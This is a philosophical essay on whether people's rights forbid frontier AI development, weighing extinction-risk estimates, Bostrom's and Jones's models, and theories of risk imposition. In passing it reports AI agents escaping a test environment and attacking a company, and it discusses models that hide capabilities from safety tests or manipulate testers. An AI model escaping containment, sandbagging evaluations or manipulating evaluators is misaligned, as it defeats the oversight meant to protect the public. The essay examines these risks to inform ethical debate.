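# Do People's Rights Forbid Building Potentially Catastrophic AI?

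## What developers risk, and the concepts needed to judge it

Moral rights are claims that people hold against one another simply as persons, whether or not any law backs them. The clearest example is the right not to be killed. Philosophers disagree about whether that right also covers exposure to a mere chance of death. They long debated this using examples such as factories, fast driving and low-flying aircraft, and now they also debate it for AI. Frontier developers are the few companies and state projects that build the most capable AI systems of their time. Some of the people who work for them believe that a future system could kill all or nearly all living people. Below, "catastrophe" means that outcome, except where a source uses the word more broadly.

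If those people are right, a frontier developer that goes ahead puts everyone in danger, including billions who have never used its products. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would add up the likely gains and losses, while a rights theorist would start from what the developer owes each individual. Both need some idea of how large the danger is, but nobody has a good estimate.

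### Estimates of the risk

The best-known warning from company leaders is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence from mid-2023 that ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war but gives no probability. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind as signatories. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would run ahead of anyone's ability to understand or control them, but they gave no probability either.

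Individual staff members have been blunter. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend), put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. He gave this estimate in September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in protest. According to the Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Hubinger was giving his own view, not the company's, and later added that today's models pose little risk. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the chance was at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*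 (2026) reports higher estimates of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who gave no time frame, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who assumed that governments do not regulate and companies do not slow down together.

These people are answering different questions, with different time horizons and conditions, and they are not a random sample. Irving and Nanda both appear in filmed interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade concedes it recruited through its own contacts and ended up with too many members of safety teams. Some warnings also concern outcomes other than extinction. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within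 six months that kills very large numbers of people or topples the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes such a short timetable for an overthrow as an outlier even among people who fear the worst from AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, by contrast thinks the danger of an AI takeover is overblown and, in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), worries more about a few firms controlling what everybody reads.

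The research group AI Impacts has polled published AI researchers four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024, though those results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers gave a median probability of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. About half the respondents, across three wordings of the question, said 10% or more. The median had been 5% a year earlier. The answers varied widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, puts the lower quartile at 1% and the upper at 25%, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90% of answers in the 2023 round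 ran from 0% to 70%.

There are reasons to be cautious about the 10% figure. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers, but only about a tenth replied, and its team thinks the sample probably includes too few staff of frontier companies, who now publish less. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment. People could lose control of their future and still be alive, so a respondent's figure for extinction alone can only be the same or lower. Wording affects the answers too. In the same survey, the researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect all occupations to be automated until 2098, though the two events sound nearly identical. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that the extinction question is slanted. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that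 misconceptions about the method have led people to underrate it.

Professional forecasters give lower estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Kauk notes that behind this figure, experts in the field and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) differ about tenfold. The superforecasters gave the lower estimates, which puts them well under 1%. In Saeri and colleagues' own study, 272 experts revised their estimates over three anonymous rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance each of a "catastrophic" result within five years. The study counted a result as catastrophic if it caused at least 100 billion dollars of loss or a million deaths, which is thousands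 of times fewer than extinction would cause.

These numbers are degrees of belief, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge of theirs. They can't be measured the way an airline's accident rate is, by counting crashes and flights, because there are no past cases of people building superhuman AI to count. In an interview quoted in the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." Asking language models doesn't help either. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 of them and got a median of 10%, but he suspects that they echo published polls. A cautious reader can take from these estimates a range, from well under 1% to above 50%, and should distrust any argument that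 works at only one point in it.

Developers' experiments have already exposed outsiders to lesser risks without their consent. In July 2026 several hundred of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. TVW mentions reports of other models that broke containment and hacked real companies. These episodes killed nobody and provide little evidence about the odds of extinction.

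### The vocabulary of rights

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the developers' position to that of a taxi driver who comes to a bridge that has begun to lift and asks his three passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, at a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the driver, Häggström observes, Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new model might put at risk. Häggström grants that the cases differ in other ways. The taxi's odds are known and AI's are not, and AI may do far more good than saving five minutes. He thinks the differences together call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases will doubt that the difference in benefits calls for more restraint.

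The driver's question matters only if the passengers hold something that he needs them to give up. They hold a *claim-right*, which is a right that others owe it to the holder to respect. If Ana lends Ben twenty dollars until Friday, she has a claim-right to repayment and he has a duty to repay her. Her right and his duty are the same relation, described from each side. Ana's right holds only against Ben, whereas the right not to be killed holds against everyone and requires only that they refrain from killing the person who holds it.

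To have a *liberty-right* to do something is to have no duty not to do it. A woman who sees a coin on the pavement is at liberty to pick it up, but so is everyone else in the street, and someone who reaches it first does not wrong her. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished liberties from claim-rights in 1913. The distinction matters whenever a developer says "we have a right to build this", which may mean only that the developer has no duty not to build it. If other people hold a claim-right against the danger and have not given it up, the developer does have that duty and so lacks the liberty. A developer therefore cannot disprove the claim-right by asserting the liberty, because whether the claim-right exists has to be settled first.

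To *infringe* a right is to act against it. A hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks the window of a locked cabin to get out of the cold infringes the owner's right, though hardly anyone would say she did wrong. To *violate* a right is to infringe it without sufficient justification, as a burglar does who breaks a window to steal the television. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson emphasized this distinction. It implies that building dangerous AI could infringe everyone's rights and still be justified, so an argument that it violates those rights must also show that the justification is insufficient. Some philosophers reject the distinction. They say the cabin's owner never had a right to keep freezing hikers out, and that acting against a right always violates it.

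People *waive* a right when they release someone else from the duty it imposes, usually by consenting. If the taxi passengers had agreed to the jump, they would have waived their right not to be put through it. Each passenger would have had to agree individually, because two of them cannot release the driver from his duty to the third.

The last term, *side constraint*, comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and means a limit on what an agent may do that holds even when breaking it would prevent more breaches by others. Suppose a man can stop two bicycle thefts only by stealing a third bicycle and giving it to the thieves. If his only aim were to minimize thefts, he should steal it. If the right against theft is a side constraint, he may not, because he is responsible for how he treats the third owner, while the thieves are responsible for the other two thefts. A developer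 who builds a dangerous system to keep a more reckless rival from building one first is in a roughly similar position.

### The running example

Suppose a frontier developer's project has probability *p* of killing all 8.2 billion people now alive, and otherwise kills no one. Let *p* be 1%, 0.01% or one in a million. In the December 2024 survey, about three quarters of the researchers put the combined probability of extinction and disempowerment at 1% or higher. The two lower values are for readers who think such surveys greatly overstate the risk, and they test whether a right against risk ceases to apply when the risk is small enough.

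The example simplifies by treating *p* as known and leaving out disasters in which AI kills many people but not all. It also takes *p* to cover the whole project, including every model the developer trains and releases along the way, because small risks add up. Häggström warns that if developers treated a 2% risk as acceptable for each new model, extinction would be more likely than not after a few dozen releases. At 1% per release, with independent risks, the total risk would pass one half at the sixty-ninth release.

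A more ordinary hazard than the AI project would be a factory that emits a pollutant that reaches everyone on Earth and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each person, independently of the rest. The probability that an act kills a given individual is its per-person risk. At the lowest value of *p*, the AI project has the same per-person risk as the factory, but its effect on the population is very different.

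| Per-person risk | Pollutant | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 82 million people die, almost for certain | 1% chance that all 8.2 billion die; otherwise no one does |
| 0.01% | About 820,000 people die, almost for certain | 0.01% chance that all 8.2 billion die; otherwise no one does |
| One in a million | About 8,200 people die, almost for certain | One-in-a-million chance that all 8.2 billion die; otherwise no one does |

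With *N* people, the average number of deaths is *pN* in both columns. The two hazards differ in the spread around that average, which a calculation of expected deaths leaves out. If *p* is one in a million, the standard deviation for the pollutant is √(*Np*(1−*p*)), or about 91 deaths, so the toll will almost certainly fall between 7,900 and 8,500. For the AI project, the standard deviation is *N*√(*p*(1−*p*)), or about 8.2 million deaths. The deaths in the AI case are perfectly correlated, because if the project kills anyone, it kills everyone.

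For that reason each person's risk equals the risk to the whole species. With the pollutant, a manager can truthfully tell any individual that her own danger is tiny while knowing that thousands of people will die. With AI, if each person's danger is tiny, so is the danger to humanity, and if *p* really is one in a million, then in all likelihood nobody will ever be harmed. But the factory leaves nearly everyone alive to complain, sue and compensate the victims' families, whereas an AI catastrophe would leave nobody to bring a claim or pay it. It would also kill the developer's own staff, who chose to run the same risk *p* that they impose on a farmer who has never heard of them.

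## Weighing the risk against the benefits

The strongest consequentialist case for going ahead starts from the fact that the farmer who has never heard of the AI project will die even if nobody builds the AI, probably within a few decades. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks how long people now alive can expect to live with and without superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. About 170,000 people now die every day, and such a system might cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

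### Surgery or roulette

Critics of AI companies often compare them to people playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks a patient with severe heart disease is a better comparison. Someone who refuses to play roulette goes home healthy, but a patient who refuses a bypass may have only months left, so he can sensibly accept a real chance of dying during surgery.

Bostrom's simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Let L₀ be the average remaining life expectancy without it and L₁ the life expectancy if it succeeds. If the attempt has probability *p* of killing everyone immediately, it lengthens the average life when (1 − *p*)L₁ is greater than L₀, or *p* < 1 − L₀/L₁. Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years. He supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, which makes L₁ about 1,400 years. The break-even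 risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%, still well above the 10% that the median AI researcher gave for extinction or disempowerment.

On these assumptions, the benefits in the running example far outweigh the risk. At *p* = 1% the project's expected death toll is 82 million, which is how many people ordinary causes kill in about sixteen months. At 0.01% the toll equals about five days of ordinary deaths, and at one in a million about seventy minutes' worth. The comparison somewhat overstates the case for AI, because superintelligence could not end those deaths immediately, and most people who die of disease are old, so they lose fewer years than the average victim of a catastrophe would. Still, someone who wants to delay the project for a decade has to explain why several hundred million deaths in the meantime matter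 less than the risk.

### How long to wait

Delay might also make the project safer, and Bostrom's second model includes this possibility. Suppose safety research reduces the risk at a steady rate *r*. Each year of delay lowers the chance of catastrophe, but some people die before they can benefit. If *m*₀ is the annual death rate now (1/40) and *m*₁ is the rate after success (1/1,400), life expectancy is highest if launch occurs when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

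If the starting risk is 50% and researchers can remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a wait of a little over nine years, which lowers the risk at launch to 19%. If they can instead remove nine tenths a year, it gives a wait of twenty months, which lowers the risk to about 1%. If they can remove only a hundredth a year, it gives an immediate launch at 50%, because the small gain in safety would not make up for the deaths during a wait. Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and progress in reducing it is neither very fast nor very slow.

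Bostrom adds refinements that rarely move the date by decades. In the nine-year case, discounting future years of life by 3% annually lengthens the wait to about eleven years, because distant centuries count for less. Assuming that life after success is twice as good cuts the wait to under seven years. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, which suggests that additional years are worth less to someone who already expects many. Allowing for this, using a typical figure from health economics, brings the wait back up to a little over eight years.

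Safety research will probably advance unevenly, though. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after a system of roughly human ability exists, because researchers can then test that system instead of its weaker predecessors. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

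He also warns that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody controls the timing of AI, and an attempt to slow it down could push the work into secret programmes or become a permanent ban.

The models also depend heavily on *r*, which nobody knows. Gan (2026) studies this uncertainty in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In his scenario, which uses the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the chance of an irreversible loss of human control (a wider category than extinction) is 75% if development goes at full speed. Doing safety research first and catching up on development afterwards reduces that chance to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would otherwise get from AI over five years. The risk falls this far only if safety research is productive enough, and a regulator has to commit to a policy before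 finding out whether it is.

### Riches, long life and the Faust parameter

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but adds a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it, a figure he admits is made up. Because the growth rate is ten times the risk, people should stop using AI once a year of life is worth more than ten times annual consumption. In the United States a year of life is now worth about six times annual consumption, and the multiple rises as people get richer.

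How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. In Jones's model, people should then run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. At γ = 2, well-being has a ceiling, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, even at γ = 1.

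In a second model the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the technology. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking for different benefits:

| Result of success | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% annual growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption, with the future discounted less | 91% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
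| Infinite consumption and half the death rate, with the future discounted less | 99% | 91% | 91% |

Jones finds the left-hand column hard to believe, because at exactly γ = 1 any risk short of certain annihilation would be worth taking for infinite consumption. In the other columns, money alone, even an infinite amount, justifies a risk of only a few per cent. Longer lives justify a much higher risk, because a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction are the same kind of good. Bostrom's numbers are so high for the same reason, since the main benefit he counts is extra life. He uses a curvature of only 0.26, but it applies to years of life and can't be compared directly with Jones's γ.

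A risk of 10% is thus acceptable in some cells of the table and much too high in others. A risk of 1%, the highest value in the running example, is acceptable in every cell except the 0.9% one. The example's two lower values are acceptable in every cell.

Someone can also pick a limit directly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI that person's Faust parameter. Häggström reports that Aaronson put his own at 2% because many other things could wipe humanity out and AI might prevent them. Some readers mistook the 2% for an estimate of the danger. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson joked that he had got it by taking the geometric mean of the 50% that his most worried friends would consider sane and the 0.1% that everyone else would. The number therefore reflects his attitude more than a calculation, but it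 is a useful yardstick. Someone with the same limit should accept all three values of *p* in the running example, but should reject the surveyed researchers' 10% if that figure were for extinction alone.

### Counting people not yet born

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only people alive now. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, would also count everyone whom extinction would prevent from existing. (Theories of rights treat such people differently, since it is unclear whether someone who will never exist can hold a right.) Bostrom earlier estimated, on assumptions Häggström describes as conservative, that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. With that number in place of 8.2 billion, the expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk rises from 8,200 lives to 10 billion, and the expected loss from a 1% risk is 100 trillion lives.

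The case for hurrying then fails. A year's delay means about 62 million deaths at present death rates, but with 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the delay is justified if it lowers the risk of extinction by as little as six in a billion. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be right for this reason. Jones gets an even stricter result in the special case where AI brings only wealth and people do not discount the future at all. The acceptable risk is then zero, so they should never build it.

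But longtermism does not always lead to that answer. Suppose humanity has a chance S₀ of surviving its other dangers without superintelligence and a better chance S₁ with it. If survival is all that matters, building it now beats never building it whenever *p* < 1 − S₀/S₁, which is Bostrom's formula with survival in place of lifespan. If the chances were 90% and 95%, the limit would be about 5%. This formalizes Aaronson's reason for accepting some risk. The limit is also high in the bottom row of Jones's table, for a different reason. When AI halves the death rate, future generations live longer too, and more people are alive at any time, so a planner who cares about the future has more to gain from success.

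Häggström distrusts the longtermist calculation, though he has some sympathy for longtermism. Multiplying a very small probability by a huge number of lives reminds him of Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward should make a person believe in God. With a large enough estimate of future people, the calculation would make crossing the street too dangerous, because there is always some chance that it will set off a global disaster. He thinks the prospect that everyone now alive could be killed within a few years is reason enough to act.

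### Who decides for the patient

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström expresses dismay at Bostrom's paper, though he counts Bostrom among the thinkers who most shaped his own views on AI. He accuses Bostrom of giving himself a way to escape criticism. Häggström argues that readers will conclude that hurrying is worthwhile even at a high risk, and that if anyone objects, Bostrom can say he was just working out what follows if only existing people count. The charge is partly fair. Bostrom states the restriction in his subtitle and abstract, but he still ends with a slogan that people in power could easily take as advice.

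Häggström also objects that many people care about future generations. He suspects most people would think it mad to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000. Bostrom does allow for concern about others, but only those now alive. Grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while younger people want to hurry for their parents' sake, and Bostrom supposes that these preferences roughly cancel out. Häggström's last objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, though he would not require everyone to agree, which would amount to a ban.

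A consequentialist can accept much of this and adjust the calculation. If people dread the gamble or would rather their grandchildren inherited a world they recognize, that can count against building the AI. A rights theorist would still object, because the patient in the surgery example decides for himself. An AI company is more like a surgeon who operates on the whole town without asking, after calculating that the average resident will live longer. That calculation includes the size of the risk and the benefit, but not who imposes the risk, who bears it, or what authority those imposing it have to decide for those who bear it.

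Bostrom notes that *p* can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. His formula therefore treats a machine certain to kill 96% of people exactly like one that exposes everyone to a shared 96% risk of death. If the first machine gave each survivor 1,400 years, the average would be 56 years, more than the 40 in the earlier example, so building it would be justified under the simple model. Bostrom does not propose this. Jones acknowledges that his own model likewise treats a policy that kills a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. He adds that many people feel the two should not count equally, which could mean accepting less risk of extinction than his table allows.

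Consequentialists can reply by giving extra weight to those who fare worst, which would count heavily against the machine. Bostrom notes, however, that when applied to the timing of AI, such weighting tends to favour speed, because the old, the sick and the poor have least to lose by hurrying. Consequentialists can also reply that refusing to build is itself a decision made for other people. A government that bans superintelligence decides for a woman with a cancer that only superintelligence might have cured, without her agreement. As for authority, they can favour public control of AI because executives who stand to gain money and glory are poor judges of the risk, though this argument would fail if the executives turned out to be the better judges.

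The rights theorist answers that no one owes it to the woman with cancer to build a dangerous machine, but everyone has a right not to be killed by one. The consequentialist doubts that the difference between killing people and failing to save them can outweigh 170,000 deaths a day.

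## The view that exposing everyone to the risk infringes everyone's rights

An AI project that turns out well kills nobody, so anyone who says that it infringes people's rights before the outcome is known has to say which right it infringes. Philosophers usually start with a smaller case. A man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the stranger never finds out. Martin Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, points out that this still looks like an infringement of the stranger's rights. The man's pleasure could not justify it, however great. A bystander could use force to stop him, and the state could punish him afterwards.

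### From exposure to infringement

The simplest explanation is that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, as well as a right not to be harmed by them. David McCarthy defends this risk-right view in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997) because it explains many other judgments, such as why a scientist may not expose someone to radiation without her agreement. Sven Ove Hansson similarly holds that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, which other considerations, such as a fair exchange of risks, can override.

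The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that a risk takes away safe options even from someone it never injures. A hidden trap removes the option of stepping safely on that spot, even for a walker who happens to go round it. Kenneth Simons, reviewing the book for the online law journal Jotwell, objects that some risks make none of a person's choices more dangerous than the others. If a surgeon accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient, it could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does. Another Jotwell contributor objects that once the revolver has clicked on an empty chamber, the victim has the same options as before.

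AI resembles the sponge, since a farmer can't reduce her risk by staying indoors or moving abroad. But Thomas Rowe's *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm* describes the interest Oberdiek has in mind as one in having enough safe options. A danger that reaches everywhere could damage that interest more than any trap. At *p* = 1%, everything the farmer might do carries at least a 1% risk of death for as long as the danger lasts. At one in a million, her options are almost as safe as before, so Oberdiek's argument gives her a much weaker complaint.

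If the risk-right view is correct, it applies to the running example as follows:

1. Each person has a claim-right that others not expose her to a risk of death.
2. A developer whose project has probability *p* of killing everyone exposes each of 8.2 billion people to that risk.
3. Apart perhaps from the developer's own staff, hardly anyone has waived the right by consenting.
4. The project therefore infringes about 8.2 billion claim-rights.
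5. Infringing a right is wrong without sufficient justification, so the developer has to provide one.

Someone might reject the second step because the machine would do the killing, not the developer. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) argues in *The Realm of Rights* that a chain of causes can run through somebody else's voluntary act. In her example, a neighbour's remark about the hot weather so enrages a man that he shoots the mailman in the foot. She says the neighbour caused the injury but was not to blame for it. A developer who has read the warnings and builds the machine anyway has much less of an excuse.

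The argument does not show that the project is wrong, because the developer may have a justification. McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. To be justified, an infringement must do enough good to "sufficiently" outweigh this burden, and a heavier burden requires more good. He allows that some burdens may be too heavy for any amount of good to justify.

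He doesn't say how much is sufficient. Suppose the expected gain has to be *k* times the expected loss. In Bostrom's simple model, each person has a probability 1 − *p* of gaining L₁ − L₀ years of life and a probability *p* of losing L₀ years, so the condition is (1 − *p*)(L₁ − L₀) ≥ *k* × *p* × L₀. If *k* is 1, this is Bostrom's own test, and 20 extra years on top of 40 justify a risk of up to 33%. If *k* is 10, the limit falls to just under 5%, and if *k* is 100, to 0.5%. If success means living 1,400 years, the limits are 77% when *k* is 10 and 25% when *k* is 100. A right against risk can therefore make the test much stricter and still permit a developer who expects enormous benefits to proceed. Of the three values of *p* in the running example, only 1% fails any of these tests, and only when *k* is 100 and success adds 20 years.

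### Häggström's verdict

Häggström reaches a firmer conclusion without relying on a right against risk as such, though in his taxi example the driver does need the passengers' permission. He believes that the current risk is well into double-digit percentages. He says the highest risk he would accept is far lower, but declines to give a figure. Because others dispute his estimate, he puts the burden of proof on developers, who he says should demonstrate that a system's risk is small before they deploy it.

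He argues that they can't do this with their current safety tests, which check whether a model could, for example, break into computer systems or help someone build weapons of mass destruction. No finite set of tests covers everything a model may encounter once the public is using it. A model may also recognize a test and hide what it can do, so the results are reliable only if the model is unable or unwilling to deceive its testers, which is part of what they need to find out. Testing also requires the developer to run the model internally, so a model that is good at manipulating people could manipulate the testers before it is released. Häggström concludes that building ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees of safety is "morally impermissible".

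Häggström compares the developers to the physicists of the Manhattan Project, who investigated whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists concluded in their report that this was very unlikely but called for more work. OpenAI similarly wrote in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources, and that more research was needed. The physicists went ahead with their test, and OpenAI released GPT-4. Scientists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but for McCarthy this would not settle whether the test was permissible, because he judges acts by their expected consequences rather than their actual ones. Häggström was writing about the release of GPT-5, and by the same standard, the absence of a catastrophe does not show that OpenAI was entitled to release it.

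Häggström's argument is weakest on the burden of proof. A sceptic such as LeCun could ask why anyone should have to disprove the danger before starting work on AI. On the risk-right view, the answer is that people who act against someone else's right owe a justification. A man who drives off in his neighbour's car has to explain himself, but the neighbour needn't explain why she wants it left alone. If people have no right against being exposed to the risk, the demand for proof needs some other support.

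### Driving to work

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker argues in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people who believe in strict moral duties can hardly oppose AI without hypocrisy. They drive to work, though they might run somebody over, and they talk to people, though they might give them the flu. If endangering others were always wrong, they would have to stop doing both. If they reply that AI is more dangerous than driving, he says, they are arguing about numbers and have accepted consequentialism. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines the first objection, that a right against risk would rule out ordinary life.

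Decker's point about numbers is easier to answer. Someone can care about the size of a risk without thinking that only total gains and losses matter. A consequentialist who sets *k* at 1 and a rights theorist who sets it at 10 both use arithmetic, but they disagree about what a developer may do to people for their own or others' benefit.

McCarthy accepts that a Sunday drive infringes the rights of people along the road, but says the infringement is so slight that the pleasure of the drive justifies it. Smith finds this hard to accept. Making toast carries perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills the neighbour. If someone's preference for toast over bread is enough to justify infringing her right, the right seems to count for very little. Smith cites the philosopher Fei Song for this objection, known as the "cheapening of rights". McCarthy suspects that it appeals to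 people only because they still half-believe rights are absolute.

Smith also tests the view with a safer form of Russian roulette. The player picks a revolver at random from an enormous set in which only one is loaded, so his victim is less likely to die than the toast-maker's neighbour. Yet the game still seems plainly wrong, and making toast still seems plainly permissible. McCarthy would say that the player intends to impose a risk, while someone who makes toast merely foresees one. Smith replies with a man whose toaster is broken and who plays the game because a third party has promised him toast if he does. This man doesn't want to endanger anybody, but he seems hardly better than the original player. AI developers don't want to endanger anybody either, and if Smith is right, that does little to excuse them. They can still say that curing diseases is a much better reason for creating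 a risk than getting toast is.

### Where a threshold could lie

A more popular reply to the driving objection is the threshold view, on which a risk infringes a right only if it is high enough. On this view, driving and making toast infringe nobody's rights, but ordinary Russian roulette does. Someone who holds this view can still permit some high risks, for example when the people at risk consent or when taking the risk prevents a disaster.

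Thomson discusses the threshold view using the example of a man who clears his land and throws a log onto the highway. One person walks there every morning. Another is in Hong Kong but could conceivably change his plans, fly in and trip over it. Thomson would rather not say that the man has infringed a claim of everyone who might have turned up. But if only high risks infringe claims, she asks, "how high is high?" The walker might also bruise himself, break an arm or break his neck, so there is no single harm whose probability anyone could compare with the threshold. The running example avoids this last difficulty because its only harm is death. Thomson doesn't think the wrongness of Russian roulette depends on a right against risk. She says it is wrong because the player imposes a high risk with nothing to justify it. An AI project with a high *p* could be wrong for the same reason.

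McCarthy's main objection to a threshold concerns risks spread over many people. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that a one-in-100,000 risk of death is high and a one-in-a-million risk is not. In his example, Smith can dump a chemical in a pond, giving one neighbour a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, or in a river, giving each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance. On the threshold view, only dumping it in the pond infringes a right, although dumping it in the river has a 63% chance of killing somebody if the risks are independent. The view also implies that the pollutant in the running example, at *p* = one in a million, would infringe nobody's right against risk, although it would kill about 8,200 people.

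This objection largely doesn't apply to the AI project, because each person's risk of dying is also the risk that anyone dies at all. But a threshold on per-person risk doesn't account for the size of the disaster. It treats a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person the same as a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone.

Philosophers have given few reasons for choosing any particular number, but regulators have had to choose one. British safety guidance developed for nuclear power stations sets one in 10,000 as the highest annual risk of death that a member of the public should have to bear from a hazardous plant, and one in a million as a broadly acceptable risk. American and European rules for certifying airliners are meant to limit the chance of each type of failure that would cause a catastrophic crash to about one in a billion per flight hour. The table compares these levels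 with the risk from the AI project, assuming that all of it falls within one year.

| *p* | British limits for the public | Hours of flying with the same risk from one such failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 times the upper limit | 10 million (about 1,140 years) |
| 0.01% | At the upper limit | 100,000 (about 11 years) |
| One in a million | At the broadly acceptable level | 1,000 (about six weeks) |

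A project with a 1% risk of catastrophe would be far above any threshold taken from nuclear practice. At one in a million it would probably pass, and at 0.01% the answer would depend on which of the two British figures marks the level at which a risk starts to infringe rights. The lower figure seems the better threshold, because operators whose risks fall between the two must still reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable, which looks more like McCarthy's sliding scale than like freedom to impose the risk. Regulators also designed these limits for accidents that most of the population would survive, so they probably would not accept the same odds for humanity as a whole.

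Smith proposes a threshold based on how abnormal the harm would be, not how probable it is. A harm is more abnormal the more special explanation it would need if it happened. If a toaster fire killed a neighbour, people would want to know about the wiring, the alarm and why nobody put the fire out. A death in a game of Russian roulette would need no such explanation, even if the game included many empty revolvers. On this account, people have a right not to be exposed to a risk if the resulting harm would be normal enough.

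For AI, the argument then depends on how a catastrophe would come about rather than on *p*. People who think that training easily produces powerful systems with goals of their own will see extinction as a normal result of building them, while those who think extinction would take a series of unlikely failures will see it as more like the toaster fire. After AI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026, it is harder to regard a loss of control as abnormal, although several more things would have to go wrong before everyone died.

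### Thirty-five releases

A developer could stay below any threshold by splitting its risks into small enough portions, but Häggström warns that the risks of repeated releases add up quickly. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the probability of catastrophe after *n* releases is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% after ten releases and about 51% after 35. Keeping the total risk for 35 releases to 2% would mean limiting each release to about 0.058%, or one in 1,700.

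The risks may not be independent. Suppose the 2% reflects doubt about whether this kind of AI is dangerous at all, and that if it is, the first release will kill everyone. If people survive the first release, the other 34 then add no risk, and the total stays at 2%. But later models will probably be more capable, and the harmlessness of an early model may be weak evidence that later ones are safe. The true total could be well below 51% or above it.

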